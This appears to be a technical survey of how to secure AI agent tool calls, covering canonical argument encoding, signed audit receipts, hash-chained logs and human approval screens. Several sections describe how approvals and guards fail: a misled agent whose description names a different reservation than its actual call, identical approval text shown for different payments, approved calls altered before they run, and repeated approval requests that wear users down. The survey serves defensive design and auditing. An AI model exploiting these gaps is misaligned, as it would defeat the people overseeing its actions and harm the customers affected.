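A strict check needs clear error messages to be practical. Caldeira sent the same incomplete transfer to two versions of his tool, one with the approval rule in its schema and one with the rule only in its description. The first returned an error identifying the missing approval code, and the agent copied the code from its instructions and completed the transfer on the second attempt. The second returned only "transfer rejected", and the agent did not correct the call. This is one prepared example rather than a measurement.

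According to Caldeira, an agent making such a repair may copy an approval code that an authorised source has given it but must never invent one. The framework should also cap the number of attempts and refuse to resend the same faulty arguments. A refusal under the bank's rules, such as for insufficient funds, shouldn't start a repair.

Repairing malformed calls can hide problems, as tolerating malformed input does in other protocols. If a tool's argument has a confusing name, software that quietly corrects every call removes the reason to rename it. A developer can avoid this by counting the repairs for each tool and fixing the schemas of the tools whose calls are repaired most often.

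### How developers can test their own layer

Round-trip tests, like those described earlier for adapters and gateways, are the easiest to start with. For canonical JSON, a developer can parse a recorded call, write it out again, and check that no value has changed. This would catch parsers that convert strings resembling dates or large numbers into other types while reading, so that the string "055" can come back as "55". Rundgren and colleagues, who describe this fault, require parsers to keep such values as strings and convert them in a later step.

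Rundgren and colleagues supply a conformance suite for canonical JSON, which is a set of inputs with known correct outputs. It includes sample data for the order of names and a large file of numbers. They also suggest generating random numbers and comparing the output with that of V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. These tests cover only the last step, in which a program writes the call out.

*Faramesh* (2026) lists properties that developers can test adapters for. Every action should have exactly one canonical form, two requests with the same effect should have the same form, and the result should never vary between runs. The three native versions of the airline cancellation make a good test case because they should all produce the same canonical call.

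An adapter that returned the same canonical call for every request would satisfy all of these properties. *Faramesh* also requires each decision and execution to be tied to a canonical action, but this doesn't distinguish two actions that share a canonical form. A developer therefore needs a second set of tests, using pairs of actions that the policy treats differently, such as cancelling a reservation and adding a suitcase to it. The adapter fails if both actions in any pair produce the same canonical call.

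Next, a developer can record a few days of ordinary calls, pass each one through the guard's and the executor's parsers without running the tool, and compare the results. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz's comparison program labels every value with its type, so the number 2 and the text "2" count as different. It also separates cases where both parsers accept a call but read it differently from cases where only one accepts it.

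Ordinary calls can reveal everyday problems, such as a default that only one program fills in. They also allow an estimate of how common mismatches are. If 3,000 randomly chosen calls all match, a mismatch rate of 0.1% or more is unlikely, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

This estimate applies only to calls like those in the sample. An attacker would look for unusual calls, so a clean result is no substitute for removing the second parse.

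Developers should also confirm that the guard denies whatever it doesn't recognise. They can remove a required field from harmless recorded events, or change their type to an unknown one, and check that the guard denies them. Very large calls need a similar test. The guard by Yuan and colleagues reads arguments down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 strings. If a call exceeds either limit, the guard marks it as suspicious instead of judging the part it has read.

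A stricter layer will reject some calls that used to work. Caldeira suggests running the strict version alongside the old one for a while and comparing how many calls each rejects and how many the agent then repairs. Once the strict version has replaced the old one, an alarm can flag unusual rates of validation failure, as AWS recommends. These may come from an attack or a badly configured tool.

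## What can a log, a signed record or a human approval prove?

When a customer complains that the airline has cancelled the wrong trip, someone has to find out which call the guard approved and which one ran. The guard's log usually holds the canonical call and the verdict, so if the adapter made a mistake, the log repeats it. For example, CATP's adapter for Codex lost argument boundaries, and investigators can't recover them from CATP's log.

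The guard's log records only c, the canonical call in the earlier condition T(r) = c. Signing the log makes c hard to alter later but adds no information about r, the action that ran.

*Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft, points out that whoever runs an ordinary log can change or omit entries without anyone noticing. (Internet-Drafts are working documents, not standards, and individuals can submit them to the Internet Engineering Task Force.) To address this, the draft's August version defines a signed receipt that records who made the decision, the tool, the policy's result and the time.

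### How CATP produces a receipt

CATP's receipts are designed to let an auditor check a decision later without access to the computer that made it. Zhou describes the following steps:

1. The adapter builds the canonical action, and CATP evaluates it against the current policy.
2. CATP hashes the policy and the complete canonical action.
3. It saves the action in a file and adds an entry to its log with both hashes, the decision, the matching rule and the time.
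4. Once both are safely on disk, it returns the decision to the coding agent. If it can't save them, it blocks the call.
5. When someone later requests a receipt, CATP copies the main fields of the log entry into it and signs it.

Each log entry also includes the hash of the previous one. If H is the hash function and dᵢ the content of entry *i*, the entry's hash is

eᵢ = H(dᵢ, eᵢ₋₁).

Changing an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The auditor needs the receipt, a copy of the log up to the relevant entry, and the signer's public key from a trusted source. The receipt contains the hash of the policy at the time of the decision, so the operator can't later pass off a different policy as the one the guard used.

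Enforcing a policy added a median of about 85 milliseconds to the check before each call. For Claude Code, the total rose from about 145 to 230 milliseconds. That delay would be hard to notice in a conversation, but it limited the test computer to about four checked calls per second.

### Valid signatures on contradictory records

Zhou tested the receipt verifier on 13 cases. One was correct, and the others had missing, mismatched or contradictory evidence. All 13 had valid signatures, made with a test key. The verifier gave the expected answer in eight cases, but in the other five it accepted receipts that contradicted the log entries they referred to. The contradictions were in the decision, the tool, the reason, the matching rule and the time.

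The verifier had confirmed that the signature was valid and the log intact, but had not compared those five fields. A receipt could therefore show that the guard had denied a call that the log showed as allowed. After Zhou added the missing comparisons, the verifier gave the expected answer in all 13 cases, using the same files.

Only someone with the signing key could have made these receipts, so the test doesn't show that an outsider could forge one. The comparisons protect an auditor against a dishonest operator or a bug in the program that issues receipts.

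### What a correct receipt leaves open

Zhou states that a CATP receipt that passes every check still doesn't prove that the policy is right, that an allowed action is harmless, or that the coding agent ran the recorded action. It also can't guarantee that a fully compromised computer preserved the evidence. Because receipts alone couldn't show whether Claude Code and Codex obeyed the guard, he ran eight scripted cases and inspected the files on disk. The allowed actions had taken effect and the denied ones had not.

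A chain of hashes also can't reveal that someone has deleted the newest entries, because the remaining ones still match. An outside party can detect some of these deletions by keeping a checkpoint, a short value computed from the log so far. In Zhou's test with 600 entries, an auditor with a checkpoint at entry 400 could detect a log cut to 350 entries but not one cut to 550. The released software prepares checkpoints, but the operator has to arrange for someone else to keep them.

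The key in CATP belongs to the monitoring software, so a signature made with it isn't evidence that a person agreed to anything. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), another Internet-Draft, has a section on the difference between who signed and who approved.

### A person approves what the screen displays

A person who approves tool calls judges them by what the screen shows. If two calls look the same on the screen but only one should be approved, even a careful person will get one of them wrong, as would any safety check that received the same input for both.

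*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) shows that an approval may not identify the action approved. It tested an MCP feature that lets a tool server send the user a question. The server wrote the same text for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another, and each payment ran after an "accept" response. This could happen because the server writes the message and the answer isn't tied to a particular call. The MCP specification already tells developers to use a different mode for sensitive requests.

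In many coding agents, the agent writes the description that the user approves. Suppose an airline employee has to approve cancellations, and a misled agent's description names reservation 4WQ150, but its tool call names a different one. The employee's approval is then evidence of consent to the description, not to the call.

The approver may also change the call. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), LangChain lets users edit an action's parameters before approving it. The record should then include the original call, the edited call and who edited it. Otherwise, a legitimate correction looks the same in the record as an alteration made in transit.

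### Building the display from the real action

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) defines a property called Consent Integrity for these approvals. It requires a trusted program outside the agent to build the approval display from the actual action and include the facts that matter for security. The agent must be unable to alter the display or answer for the user, and no other action may run under the approval.

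Weng's prototype enforces the last condition by storing a hash of the approved action and refusing any action whose hash differs. In a test, it refused all three substituted actions. Weng describes the test as a demonstration that the check works rather than an empirical finding.

Building a useful display is harder, because a person may not understand what a shell command does. The prototype looks for effects such as sending data over the network and labels a command "uninspectable" if it can't classify it. Weng tested it on two public collections of commands:

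| Collection | Commands | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to misuse ordinary programs | 1,330 | 10.0% passed without a prompt |
| Everyday uses of programs | 28,798 | 87.0% labelled uninspectable |

Both results depend on the prototype's list of trusted programs. A longer list would reduce the number of prompts but let more misuse pass. With the current list, the prototype would prompt users for 95.9% of the everyday commands, and they would probably stop reading the prompts.

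Weng's prototype assumes that every action passes through the trusted program and that the agent can't interfere with the display. An earlier version let no harmful command through on Weng's own test set but missed common kinds of misuse, which is why Weng trusts the 10.0% figure.

### Signing the exact call

Kodathala and colleagues go further and have the user's device sign the approved call. Their system, Agent Step-Up (ASU), uses a passkey, a private key that the user's phone uses to sign only after a check such as a fingerprint scan.

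1. The agent sends its call to a gateway on a separate computer.
2. The gateway translates the call into a canonical description Δ and computes its hash, *h*. If the policy requires approval, it stores Δ.
3. The user's phone displays a card built from Δ. The agent's explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a value computed from *h*, an ID for this approval and a random number that prevents reuse.
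5. The gateway verifies the signature and runs the stored Δ. If the agent has sent different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them.

The card lists every recipient, account and file path, with each value's type, so that different calls produce different cards. A normalization mistake in the second step would affect the card, the signature and the executed call alike, so they would still agree. Parsing a call once for both guard and executor has the same advantage. But the gateway may pass the call to a bank or a mail server, which parses it again, and the user's signature can't show how the recipient interpreted it.

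Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that checks proofs about security protocols, to verify that ASU runs only what the user approved. The proof assumes that the user decides from the card rather than the agent's text, that only the user can register the first passkey, and that the page shows the card for the same call that it asks the phone to sign. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

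The last assumption limits what the signature proves. The phone's signing component doesn't display the value it signs, so a page could show one call and obtain a signature for another. Anyone with the user's public key can verify that the phone signed *h*, but an investigator also has to trust the page to conclude that the user saw the matching call.

### Do better displays lead to better decisions?

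Kodathala and colleagues compared a card containing only the agent's description with one built from the call. They used simulated approvers on 609 combinations of tasks and attacks, and 15 language models on 23 harmful requests.

| Approver | Harmful calls let through with the agent's description | Harmful calls let through with the card |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, compares the display with the task | 54% | 3% |
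| Simulated, believes the agent's text | 54% | 54% |
| Language models | 70% | 2% |

Removing the agent's explanation from the card lowered the figure from 54% to 5% for the simulated approver that believes the agent. The language models did about equally well with or without the explanation. In one example, the agent's description of an email left out an extra recipient. All 15 models approved the email based on that description but refused it when the card listed the recipient.

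The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when they had the card. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test. The message bodies were placeholder text, and the models cited this in 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

No people took part in either study, so neither measures how often a real user would notice a wrong reservation number. When an agent kept asking for approval, the attack still succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials with a simulated person, despite ASU's limits on requests. Approving on a phone gave no measurable advantage over a trusted display on the agent's computer, but the researchers did not test an attack on that display.

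Current frameworks provide much weaker evidence. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent frameworks and libraries, and were able to test eight approval mechanisms to see whether an approved call could change before it ran. Three prevented such changes, one partly prevented them, and four did not. From reading the programming interfaces, they concluded that none produces an approval record that an outsider could verify.

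Das (2026) proposes a common rule for these frameworks in *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, an individual Internet-Draft that the IETF has not adopted. Under this rule, the software that runs a tool must hash the canonical arguments again immediately before the call and refuse it if the hash differs from the approved one. Normalization must preserve meaning, so the text "2" and the number 2 may share a hash only if the schema treats them as equal. A version posted on 5 September adds a signed receipt for every decision and requires the software to refuse any call without one.

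### The same call can have a different effect

Even when the executed call exactly matches the approved one, its effect may not be what the human approved. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a workshop paper, describes "stale consent", in which the effect is different because the facts have changed. Suppose a tool cancels the customer's next trip, and the customer books an earlier one while the request awaits approval. The call and its hash stay the same, but the tool cancels the new booking. A tool that takes a reservation number avoids this particular problem.

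Failures of both kinds have occurred in deployed products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published and fixed defects in three agent products. In 12, the approval did not cover the action that ran, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. These are selected reports, so they don't show how often approvals fail. *Approval Laundering* (2026) studies similar failures in coding agents and proposes a credential that ties each approval to the action the framework sends.

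### What an investigator could establish

If the employee approved the cancellation of 4WQ150 but the executor cancelled a different reservation, each record would show the airline part of what happened.

| Record | What the investigator learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's transcript | The model's call and the reported result | What the guard and the executor each read |
| Guard's log | The guard allowed the cancellation of 4WQ150 | Whether someone changed the log, and what the executor read |
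| Signed receipt | The key holder vouched for that entry and the policy | What the adapter lost, and what the executor read |
| Signed approval | The employee's phone signed the cancellation of 4WQ150 | What the screen displayed, and what a later program read |
| Executor's log | The executor cancelled the other reservation | What the guard approved |
| Guard's and executor's inputs, matched by call ID | The two reservations differ | Where on the path the call changed |

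The comparison in the last row works only if the executor logs the values that reached the tool's own function. Yang and colleagues record these values for structured tools. If the executor logged its call through the guard's faulty adapter, the two entries could match even when the calls differed. Keeping the original messages also helps, because an investigator can run them through a corrected adapter.

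Complete records create a privacy problem, since arguments can contain names, messages and passwords. CATP leaves out the original message partly for this reason, and Das recommends logging hashes instead of arguments. Someone comparing two hashes can tell that the calls differ, but not how. Hashes also protect short values poorly. A six-character reservation number made of capital letters and digits has about 2.2 billion (36⁶) possible values, and a computer can hash them all within minutes. A hash that uses a secret key prevents this guessing.

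Another option is to compare the calls on the machine where they run and export only the result. Yang and colleagues did this on the Linux computer they studied, so the developers' commands never left it.

### Why the comparison comes too late

The executor can log its reading only after parsing the call, and an investigator normally compares the logs after the tool has run. By then, the airline may have sold the customer's seat to someone else. Software could compare the two readings before the tool starts and stop the call if they differ, but it would then be a guard at the executor.

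A later comparison can still limit the damage. If the airline compares its logs every few minutes, it can suspend the agent after the first mismatch and look for other affected customers. It can't take back an email, but it may be able to restore a booking if the seat is still free.

If another company runs the tool server, the airline may never receive the executor's log. It can still look up the customer's reservations before and after each cancellation and check that only the approved one has changed.
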